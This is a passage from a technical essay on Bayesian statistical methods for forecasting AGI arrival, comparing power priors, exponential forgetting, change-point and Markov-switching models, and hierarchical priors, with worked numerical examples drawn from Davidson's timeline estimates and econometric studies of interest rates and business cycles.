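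Non-arrival again provides little evidence about how much to discount the early failures. At N = 100, a mixture that starts with equal weight on counting the 44 early failures and ignoring them ends with 51% on counting them, and its forecast is 10.4%.

Davidson's hedge between start dates has the same two-part form, with 15% of the initial weight on 2000 in his central estimate. If each version is scored only on the failures after its own start date, the calendar-year model at N = 300 raises the weight on 2000 from 15% to 17%, because the 1956 version is scored on 64 failures and the 2000 version on only 20. This is correct if a 2000 start means that AGI was impossible before 2000, since failure was certain in those years. If it means only that the earlier hazard was separate and unknown, the 2000 version must also be scored on the 44 earlier failures, and its weight stays at about 15%.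 The difference is small here, but the same choice determines whether the normalising constant belongs in the calculation.

### Exponential forgetting

Unlike all of these methods, exponential forgetting doesn't need a date that separates old data from new. Each year the forecaster multiplies the weight of all past observations by a factor λ slightly below one, so an observation k years old has weight λ^k. This amounts to applying a power prior again each year. Duan's work on water monitoring, where the record for a site can span a decade, includes a related idea called time-weighted power priors.

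With λ = 0.95 the weight of an observation halves about every thirteen and a half years. The 64 failures up to 2020 then count as

(1 − λ^64)/(1 − λ) = 19.2,

and no record, however long, could count as more than 20. At N = 100 this gives an 11.9% chance of AGI by 2036, if the forecast treats the coming years at full weight. A start date of 2000 gives the same figure.

The textbook version discounts the whole distribution each year, including the starting prior. This fails for a technology that has never arrived, because the only success in the calculation is the virtual one from the prior. After 64 years at λ = 0.95, that success has shrunk to 0.04, while each new failure still enters at full weight. The hazard falls to about 1/613, compared with 1/164 when every failure counts in full, so a discount meant to reduce the influence of past failures makes the forecast almost four times as pessimistic.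 The discount has to apply only to the observed failures, with the starting prior kept at full weight.

Old data must be discounted much faster for a progress indicator than for the failure record. At λ = 0.95, the estimated rate for the invented series is still only 2.7 points a year, which puts the goal 37 years away. The four fast years make up half of the total weight only when λ falls to about 0.84. Using that λ for the failure record leaves the equivalent of six years of evidence and raises the forecast at N = 100 to 13.2%.

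## Change-point models with an unknown break date

A change-point model assumes that the hazard or the rate of progress is constant within a regime, that regimes change at unknown dates, and that a regime never returns once it has ended. The model has an abrupt break, as a late start date does and exponential forgetting does not, but the forecaster estimates the break date instead of fixing it.

A common teaching example uses British coal-mining disasters from 1851 to 1962. *Change point models*, part of the documentation for the statistical programming language Stan, models the disasters as happening at one average rate before an unknown year and at another after it. The analyst starts with a prior that makes every year equally likely to be the break. For each candidate year τ, the analyst calculates the probability of the whole record if the rate had changed then, averaging over the possible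 values of both rates. Multiplying this by the prior on τ and rescaling so that the probabilities sum to one gives a posterior over break dates.

A forecast averages over that posterior and over the possibility that there was no break:

forecast = Σ P(τ | data) × F(τ) + P(no break | data) × F(0).

F(τ) is the forecast from the data after τ alone, and F(0) is the forecast from the whole record. If the rates before and after τ have independent priors, then for a given τ, the earlier data give no information about the current rate. They still affect the probability of each τ, so the stronger the evidence for a break, the more the forecast depends on recent data.

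### Chib's formulation

With several breaks, checking every possible set of dates soon becomes impractical. A 64-year record has 63 gaps between years, and five breaks can be placed in them in about seven million ways. *Estimation and comparison of multiple change-point models* (Chib, 1998) replaced the search with a hidden state that records which regime each observation belongs to. From one period to the next, the state either stays the same or moves up by one.

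| Current regime | Next period in 1 | Next period in 2 | Next period in 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | p₁ | 1 − p₁ | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | p₂ | 1 − p₂ |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Only two of these numbers are unknown. A Markov-switching model, in which regimes can recur, would need six.

The calculation alternates between the dates and the rates. Given trial values for the rates, the analyst goes forward through the record and computes the probability of each regime in each year:

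P(k in year t) ∝ [p_k × P(k in year t − 1) + (1 − p_(k−1)) × P(k − 1 in year t − 1)] × f(y_t | θ_k).

The bracket covers the two ways of being in regime k, staying there or arriving from the regime below. The last factor is the probability of that year's reading under regime k's parameters. The analyst then works backward from the final year, which must belong to the last regime, and draws a regime for each year, which gives one complete set of break dates. The analyst draws new rates given those dates and starts the next round. After thousands of rounds, the share of draws with a break in a given year estimates the posterior probability of a break in that year.

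### Priors that favour recent breaks

The prior on break dates can favour a recent break. Koop and Potter (2004), in *Prior Elicitation in Multiple Change-Point Models*, point out that a constant chance of leaving a regime makes short regimes more likely than long ones. The chain also may not reach its last regime before the record ends, so an analyst who fixes the number of regimes has to force the remaining moves in the final periods, which can put a lot of prior weight on breaks near the end.

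A uniform prior has the same problem once there are two breaks. Suppose the earlier break is equally likely to fall in any available year, and the later one in any year that remains. On a 64-year record, this puts 23% of the prior probability for the later break on its last four possible dates, compared with 6% if all its dates were equally likely. A forecaster who thinks AI entered a new era in the past few years should check how much of that conclusion comes from the prior. Koop and Potter propose a uniform prior that lets breaks fall after the end of the data, so they don't all have to fall within it.

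### How many breaks

The analyst chooses the number of breaks by comparing marginal likelihoods. A model's marginal likelihood is the probability of the data under that model, averaged over the prior for its break dates and parameters. The ratio of two models' marginal likelihoods is the Bayes factor, which is multiplied by the prior odds to give the posterior odds. An extra break never worsens the model's best fit, but it can lower the marginal likelihood because it spreads the prior over more dates and rates, most of which fit badly.

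The invented series shows the size of this penalty. Suppose its yearly change is exactly one point for sixty years and exactly ten for the next four, although the model allows a yearly scatter of five points. Each regime's rate has a normal prior centred on zero with a standard deviation of ten. A break after year 60 then makes the record nearly 70 times as probable as no break. But the forecaster did not know the date in advance, and averaging over all 63 possible dates cuts the Bayes factor to 2.3. With even prior odds, the probability of a break is therefore 69%. If there was a break, there is a 73% probability that it came within a year of the true date.

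The forecast has two peaks. Using the best estimate of the current rate for each possible break date, there is a 53% chance of reaching the goal within 13 years, and a 31% chance that there was no break and the goal is 64 years away. Four more years at ten points would raise the Bayes factor from 2.3 to more than 250, and the slow decades would have almost no weight in the forecast.

The priors on the rates matter as much as the record does. With a prior standard deviation of 100 points instead of ten, the same 64 readings favour no break by about 3 to 1. As in a robust mixture, the wider prior gives little probability to any one rate, and the break model is penalised twice because it has two unknown rates. A forecaster who picks a very wide prior to be neutral therefore makes a break harder to detect.

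Pesaran, Pettenuzzo and Timmermann (2004), in *Forecasting Time Series Subject to Multiple Structural Breaks*, applied Chib's approach to monthly interest rates on US Treasury bills from 1947 to 1997. They gave equal prior probability to every number of breaks from one to seven. The posterior probability was 82% for six breaks, 18% for seven, and almost zero for the rest. Averaging over these models gave practically the same forecasts as assuming six breaks. Their series had about 600 observations, many more than a yearly record of AI research can contain.

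Computing a marginal likelihood is laborious, so researchers often use the Bayesian information criterion (BIC) instead. BIC takes the fit at the best parameter values and subtracts a penalty for each parameter. In the simulations in *On Marginal Likelihood Computation in Change-Point Models* (Bauwens and Rombouts, 2009), BIC picked the correct model more often than the marginal likelihood did. That result comes from three models fitted to economic series, so it may not hold for very short records.

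### The classical alternative

*Estimating and Testing Linear Models with Multiple Structural Changes* (Bai and Perron, 1998) estimates break dates without priors. The method finds the dates that minimize the sum of squared errors around the fitted regimes, then tests whether adding another break improves the fit by more than chance would. It produces one set of breaks and assigns no probabilities to the alternatives. A forecaster who then extrapolates the last regime discards all the earlier data if the test finds a break and keeps all of it otherwise. The Bayesian average instead gives the earlier data gradually less weight as the probability of a break rises.

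The method also needs a minimum length for each regime. In an example that EViews, an econometrics package, takes from Bai and Perron, every regime must hold at least 15% of the sample, or 15 of 103 observations. Under the same rule, each regime in the invented series must last at least nine years, so the four fast years can't form one. With the latest break allowed, the final regime covers nine years and averages five points a year, which puts the goal 20 years away instead of ten.

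Classical and Bayesian change-point methods are closer than they look. *Linking Frequentist and Bayesian Change-Point Methods* (Ardia, Dufays and Ordás Criado, 2023) shows that a widely used classical criterion for choosing breaks, based on minimum description length, corresponds to the marginal likelihood of a Bayesian model. Analysts who use this criterion are therefore, in effect, using priors without stating them. Pesaran and colleagues object that Bai and Perron's approach is unsuitable for forecasting because it makes no allowance for breaks after the sample ends. Chib's chain has the same limitation unless a model of future regimes is added, as Pesaran and colleagues did.

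### Break dates and non-arrival

A change-point model of AGI's non-arrival has one unknown hazard before the break and another after it. Give both the same prior, with v = 1, and suppose a failures came before the break and b after. The record has probability

If the per-trial chance of arrival has a Beta(1, N − 1) prior, drawn independently for each regime, the probability of no arrival in a trials before the candidate break date and b trials after it is (N − 1)²/[(N − 1 + a)(N − 1 + b)] with a break and (N − 1)/(N − 1 + a + b) without one.

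Multiplying out shows that a break always makes the failures less probable. At N = 100, the 64 failures up to 2020 are about 95% as probable with a break in 2000 as with no break. The failures also give little evidence about the date of a break. If every year is equally likely beforehand to be the break year, the least probable year afterwards, in the middle of the record, is about 94% as probable as the most probable years, at either end.

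A forecaster who starts with a 50% probability that a break occurred in some unknown year therefore ends with 49%. That forecaster's probability of AGI by 2036 is 10.0%, compared with 8.9% if there was certainly no break, and the increase comes entirely from the prior.

Davidson hedges between start dates by putting 85% of the initial weight on 1956 and 15% on 2000. This is a change-point model with only a few possible break dates. In a footnote, he assigns the 15% to a version that counts trials in computing power and starts once an AI system has used enough of it to debug a brain-sized program. All the other versions start in 1956. The table applies the 85% and 15% to the calendar-year model and updates them on AGI not having arrived by the end of 2020. The updated weight on 2000 again depends on which of the two meanings a late start has.

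| First-trial probability | Weight on 2000 if AGI was impossible before | Weight on 2000 if the earlier hazard was unknown | AGI by 2036, fixed weights | AGI by 2036, updated weights (AGI impossible before 2000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 35% | 1.2% | 23% | 28% |
| 1/50 | 22.4% | 13.2% | 13.4% | 13.8% |
| 1/100 | 19.5% | 14.3% | 9.4% | 9.5% |
| 1/300 | 16.7% | 14.9% | 4.3% | 4.3% |
| 1/1000 | 15.5% | 15.0% | 1.5% | 1.5% |

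At 1/100, the late start gains four and a half percentage points of weight, and the forecast rises by about a tenth of a point. The weight changes much more under Laplace's rule, which makes early success likely and sixty-four failures very unlikely. The direction of the change depends entirely on how a late start is defined.

The gains in the first weight column also aren't evidence for 2000 in particular. If AGI was impossible before the start date, failure before then was certain, so a later start date always makes the record of failure more probable. For the same reason, a 2019 start would fit the record better than a 2000 start.

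### Updating over first-trial probabilities

The failures are more informative about how hard AGI is, as the earlier example with first-trial probabilities of 1/10, 1/100 and 1/1000 showed. Davidson called such a set of weights a hyperprior. The table lists that example with his other combinations. Each uses equal starting weights and counts calendar years from 1956.

| First-trial probabilities | Weights after 64 failures | AGI by 2036, fixed weights | AGI by 2036, updated weights |
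|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10, 1/100 | 17%, 83% | 13% | 10% |
| 1/10, 1/100, 1/1000 | 7.4%, 36%, 56% | 9.5% | 5.4% |
| 1/100, 1/1000 | 39%, 61% | 5.2% | 4.4% |
| 1/1000, 1/10,000 | 49%, 51% | 0.82% | 0.80% |

Updating matters when AGI was likely to arrive well before 2020 under one of the versions. Without the 1/10 version, updating changes the forecast by less than a percentage point.

Davidson at first thought that updating the weights was optional, then found that fixed weights lead to contradictions. He imagined a button that either has a 50% chance of making a sound at each press or never makes one. Someone who gives each possibility a 50% weight, and never updates it, assigns every press a 25% chance of a sound, and so a 58% chance of at least one sound in the first three presses. But the same person also believes there is a 50% chance that the button never sounds, so the chance of any sound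 can't exceed 50%. The 9.5% in the table has the same defect, because it uses the weights from 1956 and ignores what sixty-four years without an arrival imply about which version is right.

An optimistic version loses less weight in this updating if the start date is late. In one of Davidson's tests, a version that counted researcher-years, with the number of researchers growing 21% a year, started with the same weight as the calendar-year model at 1/300. With a 1956 start, the researcher-year version's weight fell from 50% to 38% by 2020, and updating lowered the joint forecast from 7.6% to 6.8%. With a 2000 start, its weight fell only to 48%, and the forecast went from 9.9% to 9.7%.

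He applied the same method to the possibility that AGI can never exist. If this hypothesis starts with 20% of the weight and the calendar-year model has the rest, its weight rises to 23% at a first-trial probability of 1/300 and to 37% at 1/50. The forecast probability of AGI by 2036 falls from 4.2% to 3.2% at 1/300, and from 12% to 7.9% at 1/50.

### When the speed-up is gradual

Every model in this section represents change as a step. Pesaran and colleagues note that tests for breaks often do not identify the form of the instability, and that a widely used class of models assumes a sequence of discrete breaks approximates it well enough.

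Suppose a series has sped up steadily from zero to ten points a year over 64 years, with a hundred points still to go. The best-fitting single break is halfway through, in a year when nothing special happened. The fitted rates are 2.5 points a year before the break and 7.5 after it, so the model underestimates the current rate by a quarter and forecasts that the series will reach the goal in 13 years. At the true current rate it would take ten years, and if the speed-up continues, a little over nine. A model without a break would do worse, because it would use the average rate of five points a year and forecast 20 years.

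Adding breaks helps, since two would raise the fitted current rate to 8.3, but the data may not support them. With a yearly scatter of five points and the earlier priors on the rates (a standard deviation of ten), the record is only about 0.6 times as probable under two breaks at their best dates as under one break at its best date. When the record is short and noisy, the model therefore tends to fit a gradual speed-up as a single step and predict too late an arrival date.

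The step approximation causes much less error when the data are years of non-arrival. If the hazard rose steadily from zero in 1956, the 64 failures count as about 32 failures at the 2020 hazard, the same as ignoring everything before 1989. With N = 100 for the 2020 hazard, the step gives an 11% chance of AGI by 2036, and a hazard that keeps rising gives 12%.

Koop and Potter avoid having to choose between a step and a slope by putting a prior on how the parameters change. The prior covers models ranging from those whose parameters drift every period to those with few or no breaks, and the data help determine where in that range the series belongs. Four fast years would provide little evidence about this, because a step and the start of a steep slope look much alike over so short a period.

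## Markov-switching models and how long a fast regime lasts

A Markov-switching model assumes that progress moves back and forth between a few regimes, each with the same rate whenever it returns. A forecaster can therefore use one to describe a fast era in AI that may give way to a slow one like the one before it. A change-point model doesn't allow this because its regimes never return.

Hamilton (1989), in *A New Approach to the Economic Analysis of Nonstationary Time Series*, developed the version of the Markov-switching model that many economists later adopted, and used it to describe booms and recessions in the postwar United States. Each period has a hidden state, fast or slow. Observed growth is the average rate for that state plus random scatter, and Hamilton also let growth depend on the four preceding quarters. The state changes at random from one period to the next, with fixed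 probabilities.

| State this year | Slow next year | Fast next year |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | q | 1 − q |
| Fast | 1 − p | p |

The chance of each state next year depends only on the state this year. Song and Woźniak (2020), in *Markov Switching*, call this the Markov property, which gives the model its name.

If a fast regime continues from one year to the next with probability p, it lasts exactly d years with probability p^(d − 1) × (1 − p), and its expected duration is 1/(1 − p) years. The expected duration is ten years when p is 0.90, twenty when p is 0.95 and fifty when p is 0.98. Most regimes are shorter than the expected duration because a few long ones raise the average. When p is 0.90, more than half end within seven years.

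### The filter

The analyst sees the growth figures but not the state, and infers the state with a filter. The filter works forward through the data as Chib's method does, except that the state can also return from fast to slow.

As an example, suppose the invented series has a slow rate of one point a year, a fast rate of ten and a yearly scatter of five, with q = 0.95 and p = 0.90. After many slow years, the filter settles at a probability of 1.3% that the current year is fast. The series then gains ten points in a year for the first time.

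Before looking at the new reading, the analyst adds the chance of staying fast to the chance of switching from slow:

0.90 × 1.3% + 0.05 × 98.7% = 6.1%.

With a scatter of five points, a ten-point gain is about 5.05 times as probable in the fast state as in the slow one. The analyst multiplies the odds of 6.1 to 93.9 by 5.05, which gives a 25% probability of being in the fast state. That probability is the starting point for the following year. Three more years of ten-point gains raise it to 64%, 88% and then 95%.

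The same calculation gives the probability of each reading given the earlier ones. Multiplying these probabilities over all the years gives the likelihood of the whole record, and the analyst can search for the rates and staying probabilities that maximize it. A Bayesian analyst instead puts priors on these parameters and alternates between drawing the states and drawing the parameters, much as in Chib's method.

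Later readings also change the probabilities for earlier years. The first fast year had a 25% probability of belonging to the fast regime when it happened, but this rises to 81% in hindsight after the fourth. Hamilton (2005), in *Regime-Switching Models*, calls such hindsight figures smoothed probabilities. Anyone trying to identify a new era in real time at first has only the lower figure.

### Estimates for US booms and recessions

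The table compares Hamilton's 1989 estimates, as reproduced in Boldin (1996), *A Check on the Robustness of Hamilton's Markov Switching Model Approach*, with two later sets from Hamilton (2014), *Macroeconomic Regimes and Regime Shifts*. One later set uses output figures alone. The other averages over the booms and recessions that a committee of the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) had already dated. Growth is at an annual rate, with the 1989 quarterly figures multiplied by four.

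| Estimate | Growth in booms | Growth in recessions | Chance a boom continues next quarter | Chance a recession continues | Expected boom, in quarters | Expected recession, in quarters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1989 paper, 1952–1984 | 4.7% | −1.4% | 0.905 | 0.755 | 10.5 | 4.1 |
| Output alone, 1947–2004 | 4.62% | −0.48% | 0.92 | 0.74 | 12.5 | 3.8 |
| NBER dates, 1947–2004 | 4.5% | −1.2% | 0.95 | 0.78 | 20 | 4.5 |

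The model finds roughly the NBER's recessions without being given their dates, and Hamilton reports that it has also tracked them well in real time. But the expected lengths are much less certain than the growth rates. In the last two rows, the chance p that a boom continues is 0.92 and 0.95, but the expected boom lasts three years in one and five in the other, because expected duration becomes extremely sensitive to p as p approaches one.

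### What recurrence does to a forecast

Because regimes return, the forecast growth rate drifts from the current rate towards a long-run average, μ. The rate expected k years ahead is

μ + (p + q − 1)^k × (current rate − μ).

In the invented series, with p = 0.90 and q = 0.95, the fast state takes up a third of all years in the long run and μ is four points a year. A forecaster who is sure the fast state holds today expects ten points a year now but only 5.2 points a year ten years from now. The slow decades still determine the rate to which progress would return, whereas a change-point model drops them once it finds a break.

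The table varies p and keeps everything else fixed. The last column gives the number of years until the expected gain reaches the remaining hundred points.

| Chance the fast regime continues each year | Expected duration | Chance it lasts ten more years | Years until the expected gain is 100 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 5 years | 11% | 28 |
| 0.90 | 10 years | 35% | 17 |
| 0.95 | 20 years | 60% | 13 |
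| 0.98 | 50 years | 82% | 11 |
| 1 | never ends | 100% | 10 |

A forecaster who extrapolates the recent rate is using the last row. The slow regime's staying probability matters less. Increasing the average slow spell from twenty years to sixty would raise the 17 years in the second row to 20.

Because regimes recur, earlier fast spells also help estimate the current fast rate. If the invented record also held an earlier fast spell of twelve years at the same rate, the standard error of the fast rate would fall from 2.5 points to 1.25. If the regimes were independent, that earlier spell would not improve the estimate of today's rate.

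Hamilton (2005) gives a general reason for expecting a regime to end. A forecaster who accepts that a break happened must think something unpredictable caused it, and something similar could happen again. Setting p = 1 rules this out, and he argued that a value below one is often more natural because recessions and financial crises end and a later government can reverse a policy. It is less clear whether this applies to research. A field doesn't usually forget its methods, so a return to the conditions of 1980 is hard to imagine, but progress could still slow to its 1980 pace if a method runs out of easy gains.

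Switching makes less difference when the evidence is non-arrival. Suppose AGI could arrive only in a fast year, with a hazard of 1/100. If the fast regime never ends, the chance of arrival within ten years is 9.6%. With p = 0.90 and q = 0.95 it is about 6%, because only about 6.4 of the ten years are fast on average. A year without AGI is also almost no evidence about the current regime, since it multiplies the odds of the fast regime by 0.99, whereas a single ten-point gain in the series multiplied them by five.

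### How long a fast regime lasts

The forecasts above took p as given. It can be estimated with the beta-distribution arithmetic of the first section, with the end of the regime in place of the arrival of AGI. If the prior on p is uniform, and the regime continued in s years and ended in e, the posterior is Beta(s + 1, e + 1).

Take 2012 as the start again and suppose the fast regime survives to the end of 2026. It has then had fourteen chances to end and taken none of them, which gives Beta(15, 1). The chance that it lasts at least ten more years is

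15/(15 + 10) = 60%.

The median remaining duration is fifteen years, but the expected duration is infinite. The chance of lasting another h years is 15/(15 + h), which falls so slowly that its sum over all future years has no limit. This happens because one unfinished spell can't rule out values of p very close to one, and it is not a prediction of endless progress. The median or the chance of lasting a stated number of years is therefore a better summary.

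The 60% depends on the assumed start date of the regime, and under this prior a later start lowers it. A regime that began in 2017 has survived nine chances to end, so its chance of lasting ten more years is 10/20, or 50%. One that began in 2022 has survived four, so its chance is 33%.

The result also depends on the uniform prior, which gives a new regime an even chance of ending after its first year. Davidson objected to the same kind of extreme starting point in Laplace's rule. A prior with one virtual exit and a starting yearly risk of ending of one in ten raises the 60% to 70%.

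Now add three finished fast spells of ten, eight and seven years. They are invented. A finished spell of ten years contains nine continuations and one exit, so the three together add 22 continuations and three exits. The posterior becomes Beta(37, 4), and the chance of ten more years is

(37 × 38 × 39 × 40)/(47 × 48 × 49 × 50) = 40%.

The expected remaining duration is now finite, at 13 years. The table shows the same calculation for other invented histories, in all of which the current regime has lasted fourteen years so far.

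| Finished fast spells | Posterior for p | Chance of ten more years | Expected years still to come |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Beta(15, 1) | 60% | infinite |
| 10 years | Beta(24, 2) | 50% | 25 |
| 10, 8 and 7 years | Beta(37, 4) | 40% | 13 |
| 3, 3 and 2 years | Beta(20, 4) | 22% | 8 |
| 30, 25 and 20 years | Beta(87, 4) | 65% | 30 |

The estimate therefore depends on which past spells count as comparable. If brief bursts of excitement in AI research count as fast regimes, the current one looks likely to end soon. If only decades-long runs in other technologies count, it looks more durable than it would with no historical data. The calculation can't show which list is right, and the list probably overrepresents long booms, since people remember them more easily than short ones.

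Small differences in counting also matter when exits are so rare. Pesaran and colleagues use a beta prior of this kind for the staying probability p in their interest-rate model, but their formula for the current regime adds one exit even though the regime hasn't ended. With a uniform prior and fourteen years without an exit, that would give Beta(15, 2) and a 37% chance of ten more years, compared with 60% without the added exit. They also approximate the mean duration as (a + b)/b for a Beta(a, b) prior, by substituting the mean of p into 1/(1 − p). This gives 10 years for Beta(37, 4), where the exact mean is 13, and 16 years for Beta(15, 1), where the exact mean is infinite.

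### Whether old regimes are likelier to end

Fixed transition probabilities imply that a regime in its twentieth year is no more likely to end than one in its second. Boldin lists this among the model's main assumptions. If the risk of ending rises with age, as human mortality does in later life, economists call this positive duration dependence.

The chance that a fast regime continues depends heavily on how its risk of ending changes with age. Suppose a fast regime had a 50% chance of lasting fourteen years, and it did. If the risk is constant, the chance of ten more years is 61%. If the risk rises in proportion to age, the chance is 26%. If the risk falls in inverse proportion to the square root of age, it is 81%.

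Business cycles offer the longest record on the question, and the findings conflict. Diebold, Rudebusch and Sichel found that expansions before the Second World War became more likely to end as they aged, but postwar ones did not. Rudebusch (2016), in *Will the economic recovery die of old age?*, concluded from recent history that a long recovery is no more likely to end than a short one. Diebold (2016), in *Hazard Functions for U.S. Expansions*, welcomed that conclusion but noted that it holds only for the postwar period. *Duration Dependence in US Expansions* disputes it for the postwar period too, finding considerable evidence that the risk of a recession within the next year or two depends on how long the expansion has lasted.

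Markov-switching models can drop the assumption by letting p depend on the regime's age. *A Markov Switching Model of GNP Growth With Duration Dependence* (Lam, 1997) did this and found that expansions became more likely to continue as they aged, the reverse of the usual worry. A new expansion had barely an 80% chance of continuing into the next quarter, rising to 90% after ten quarters and 95% after five years. Growth within an expansion also slowed with age, from about 1.6% a quarter at the start to 0.5% after eight years in one version of the model. A fast era in AI could similarly last a long time while its rate of progress slowed.

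The cause of Lam's pattern is ambiguous. A population of expansions with different but constant risks of ending would look much the same, because the high-risk ones tend to end early and leave the low-risk ones behind. Similarly, in the uniform-prior calculation, the chance of surviving one more year rises from 1/2 at the start to 15/16 after fourteen years, even though the model assumes p never changes. It rises only because the forecaster has learned that p is probably high.

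### Too few transitions

An analyst can learn about staying probabilities only from transitions, and Hamilton (2005) notes that many records have few of them. Even quarterly data on the US economy, covering several recessions, had too few for a stable answer. Boldin refitted Hamilton's model to a revised version of the same output series for 1952 to 1984, and got similar estimates only when he started the numerical search from particular values. Two other sets of estimates fitted better, but neither matched the usual division into booms and recessions. The chance that a slump continued from one quarter to the next was 0.21 in one set and zero in the other, so slumps lasted little more than a quarter on average. When he extended the sample to 1986, the solution resembling Hamilton's disappeared.

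Lam found the same fragility with a later revision of the output data. His estimated chance of staying in a recession was 0.21, against 0.76 in Hamilton's paper, and he attributed the difference to the revision because the shorter sample still gave 0.20. A change in how official statisticians add up output therefore cut the expected length of a recession from four quarters to one and a quarter. Boldin had more success with three regimes (recession, rapid recovery and normal growth) that follow one another in a fixed order, though he had to restrict how long each could last.

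There is much less data for AI. If the current fast era is the only one, the data contain one exit from the slow regime and none from the fast one. The maximum-likelihood estimate of p is then exactly one, which implies that the fast regime is permanent. The 60% figure in the last section avoids this only because the uniform prior adds a virtual exit.

A common refinement lets the transition probabilities depend on something observable, and for AI a natural choice is growth in spending on computing power. Suppose the fast regime has a 95% chance of continuing each year while spending grows and 80% once it stalls, and each year brings a 10% risk of a lasting stall. The chance that the regime lasts ten years is then 38%, compared with 60% if spending grew throughout and 11% if it were stalled throughout. All three inputs are guesses, and estimating them would take several fast eras that ended,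 some during a stall and some not. Hamilton (2005) says that most applications keep the probabilities constant because transitions are so rare.

### Regimes that do not recur

The model also assumes that a fast spell today has the same rate as earlier fast spells. Pesaran and colleagues point out that this assumption makes the estimates more efficient if it is true. If it is false, the estimates are inconsistent, meaning they don't approach the right values however much data arrives.

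Suppose an earlier boom ran for eight years at four points a year, and the present one has run for four years at ten. If a two-state model labels both as fast, it estimates a common rate of six points a year, and the forecast time to reach a goal 100 points away rises from 10 years to 17, before any allowance for the regime ending. A longer record wouldn't help, because the model would still be averaging two different rates. Adding a third state fixes this example, but the fastest state then contains only the present, unfinished boom, so there are no completed spells from which to estimate how long that state lasts.

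The same assumption means that when the fast regime ends, progress in the model can only return to a rate it has already had. If a new regime could have its own rate, the forecaster needs a distribution over possible rates, which calls for a hierarchical prior.

### Applications to AI

A limited search found no published Markov-switching model of AI progress or AGI timelines. A forecaster building one would have to rely mostly on judgement, because a short series with one recent acceleration provides little information about p.

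The nearest published work, *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially* (2026), predicts a slowdown using a different method. It challenges the exponential curve fitted by METR, which measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete. The paper splits capability into a base component and a reasoning component, and gives each an S-shaped curve that speeds up and then levels off. It dates the turning point of the base component to just after September 2024, when the first reasoning model appeared. It projects that reasoning will reach its own turning point soon, and that progress will then plateau "unless significant breakthroughs happen".

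The S-curves fit the observed models more closely than METR's curve, but the paper concedes that they use more parameters, so the comparison isn't rigorous. The paper also measures fit only on the data used to fit the curves. The plateau is partly a result of the method, since any S-curve eventually levels off. A breakthrough would be a new fast regime, but the model doesn't include a probability of one occurring. A switching model would need that probability, 1 − q, and for AI there is little data to estimate it from.

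## Pooling eras with a hierarchical prior

If each new regime has its own rate of progress, forecasting requires a distribution for that rate, which a hierarchical prior lets us estimate from past eras. The prior treats each era's true rate as a draw from a common distribution with mean μ and between-era variance τ². The more rates have differed between eras, the larger τ is and the less useful the slow decades are for estimating the current rate.

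### The weight on an era's own data

Suppose the data for one era give an estimated rate y, with standard error s, around the true rate r. The model has two levels:

y ~ Normal(r, s²), r ~ Normal(μ, τ²).

The forecaster therefore has two sources of information about r, the era's own data and the common distribution. Bayes' rule weights each by its precision, which is one divided by its variance:

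estimate of r = (y/s² + μ/τ²) / (1/s² + 1/τ²).

Multiplying the top and bottom by s²τ² gives

estimate of r = w × y + (1 − w) × μ, where w = τ²/(τ² + s²).

The estimate always lies between the era's own rate and the common mean, so statisticians call the method partial pooling or shrinkage. When τ is zero, w is zero and every era has the same rate. When τ equals s, the era's own rate and the common mean get equal weight. As τ grows without limit, w approaches one and each era's estimate approaches its own rate. An era with a long, precise record has a small s, so its estimate moves less towards the mean than that of an era with a short, noisy record.

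The forecaster doesn't know μ either. With no prior opinion about it, the best estimate is an average of the eras' rates, each weighted by 1/(τ² + s²).

In an invented example, two old eras have rates of 1.0 and 1.4 points a year, each with a standard error of 0.3, and a recent era has a rate of 4.0 with a standard error of 0.5. The goal is 40 points away.

| τ | Weight w on the recent era's own rate | Estimate of μ | Estimated recent rate | Years to the goal if the era never ends |
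|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1.63 | 1.63 | 25 |
| 0.2 | 14% | 1.71 | 2.03 | 20 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 1.91 | 2.96 | 14 |
| 1 | 80% | 2.05 | 3.61 | 11 |
| 3 | 97% | 2.12 | 3.95 | 10 |
| No limit | 100% | 2.13 | 4.00 | 10 |

The recent era's data also affect its estimate through μ, which raises their total weight at τ = 1 from the 80% in the table to 86%. The recent rate is about five standard errors above the average of the old ones, so the top two rows are hard to believe. Three eras are too few to choose confidently among the other rows.

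With only two eras, this model reduces to the commensurate prior described earlier, which centred the new rate on the old one. If each era varies around μ with standard deviation τ, the difference between two eras has standard deviation 1.41τ. The three-point shift in that example corresponds to a τ of about 2.1.

Non-arrival evidence is much less informative for partial pooling. A forecaster can draw the hazards before and after 2012 from a common distribution, so that early failures count only in part. At a first-trial probability of 1/300, the ten-year forecast then falls between the earlier figures of 2.6% for a 1956 start and 3.1% for a 2012 start. As with the discount exponent, an unbroken run of failures always favours full pooling, so a forecaster cannot use it to estimate τ.

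### Adding future breaks to Chib's model

Chib's change-point model does not allow for breaks after the data end. Adding them is not enough if each regime's parameters are independent of the others', because the forecaster then has no data on what follows a new break. Bauwens, Koop and colleagues (2011) point out in *The Contribution of Structural Break Models to Forecasting Macroeconomic Series* that the forecast then comes from the prior alone, and can be extreme if the prior is vague.

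Pesaran and colleagues filled this gap by combining Chib's change-point model with a hierarchical prior. Each regime's parameters are drawn from a common distribution, which they call a meta distribution. They place priors on its centre and spread and estimate both from all the regimes found so far. A Markov-switching model is the special case in which the common distribution allows only a few possible values.

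A forecast h periods ahead begins with the chance that the current regime ends. As in a Markov-switching model with staying probability p, the chance that it survives j more periods and then ends is p^j × (1 − p). If it does end, the analyst draws a value for the centre and spread of the common distribution, draws the new regime's parameters from that distribution, and simulates the series from there. The new regime may end too. Two further breaks within sixty months can fall in 1,770 different ways, and each has its own probability. The forecast averages over all these cases:

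forecast = P(no break) × F(current regime) + Σ P(break pattern) × F(regimes drawn from the common distribution).

The analyst repeats the calculation for each plausible number of past breaks and averages the results, with the posterior probabilities as weights.

### The Treasury bill experiment

Pesaran and colleagues tested the method on the Treasury bill series described earlier. They fitted the model to the data up to December 1997 and, from that month, forecast each of the sixty months to December 2002. Within a regime, each month's rate equalled a constant, plus a coefficient times the previous month's rate, plus random scatter. A break could change the constant, the coefficient and the size of the scatter.

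Six breaks split the data into seven regimes, each lasting roughly three to thirteen years. The variance of the scatter changed far more than the other parameters, ranging from 0.016 in the calmest regime, in the early 1960s, to 2.5 in the most volatile, from October 1979 to October 1982.

The table gives the typical size of the forecast errors, as a root mean squared error in percentage points.

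| Forecasting method | Error |
|---|---|
| Hierarchical model, new breaks allowed | 1.37 |
| Hierarchical model, last regime assumed to continue | 1.58 |
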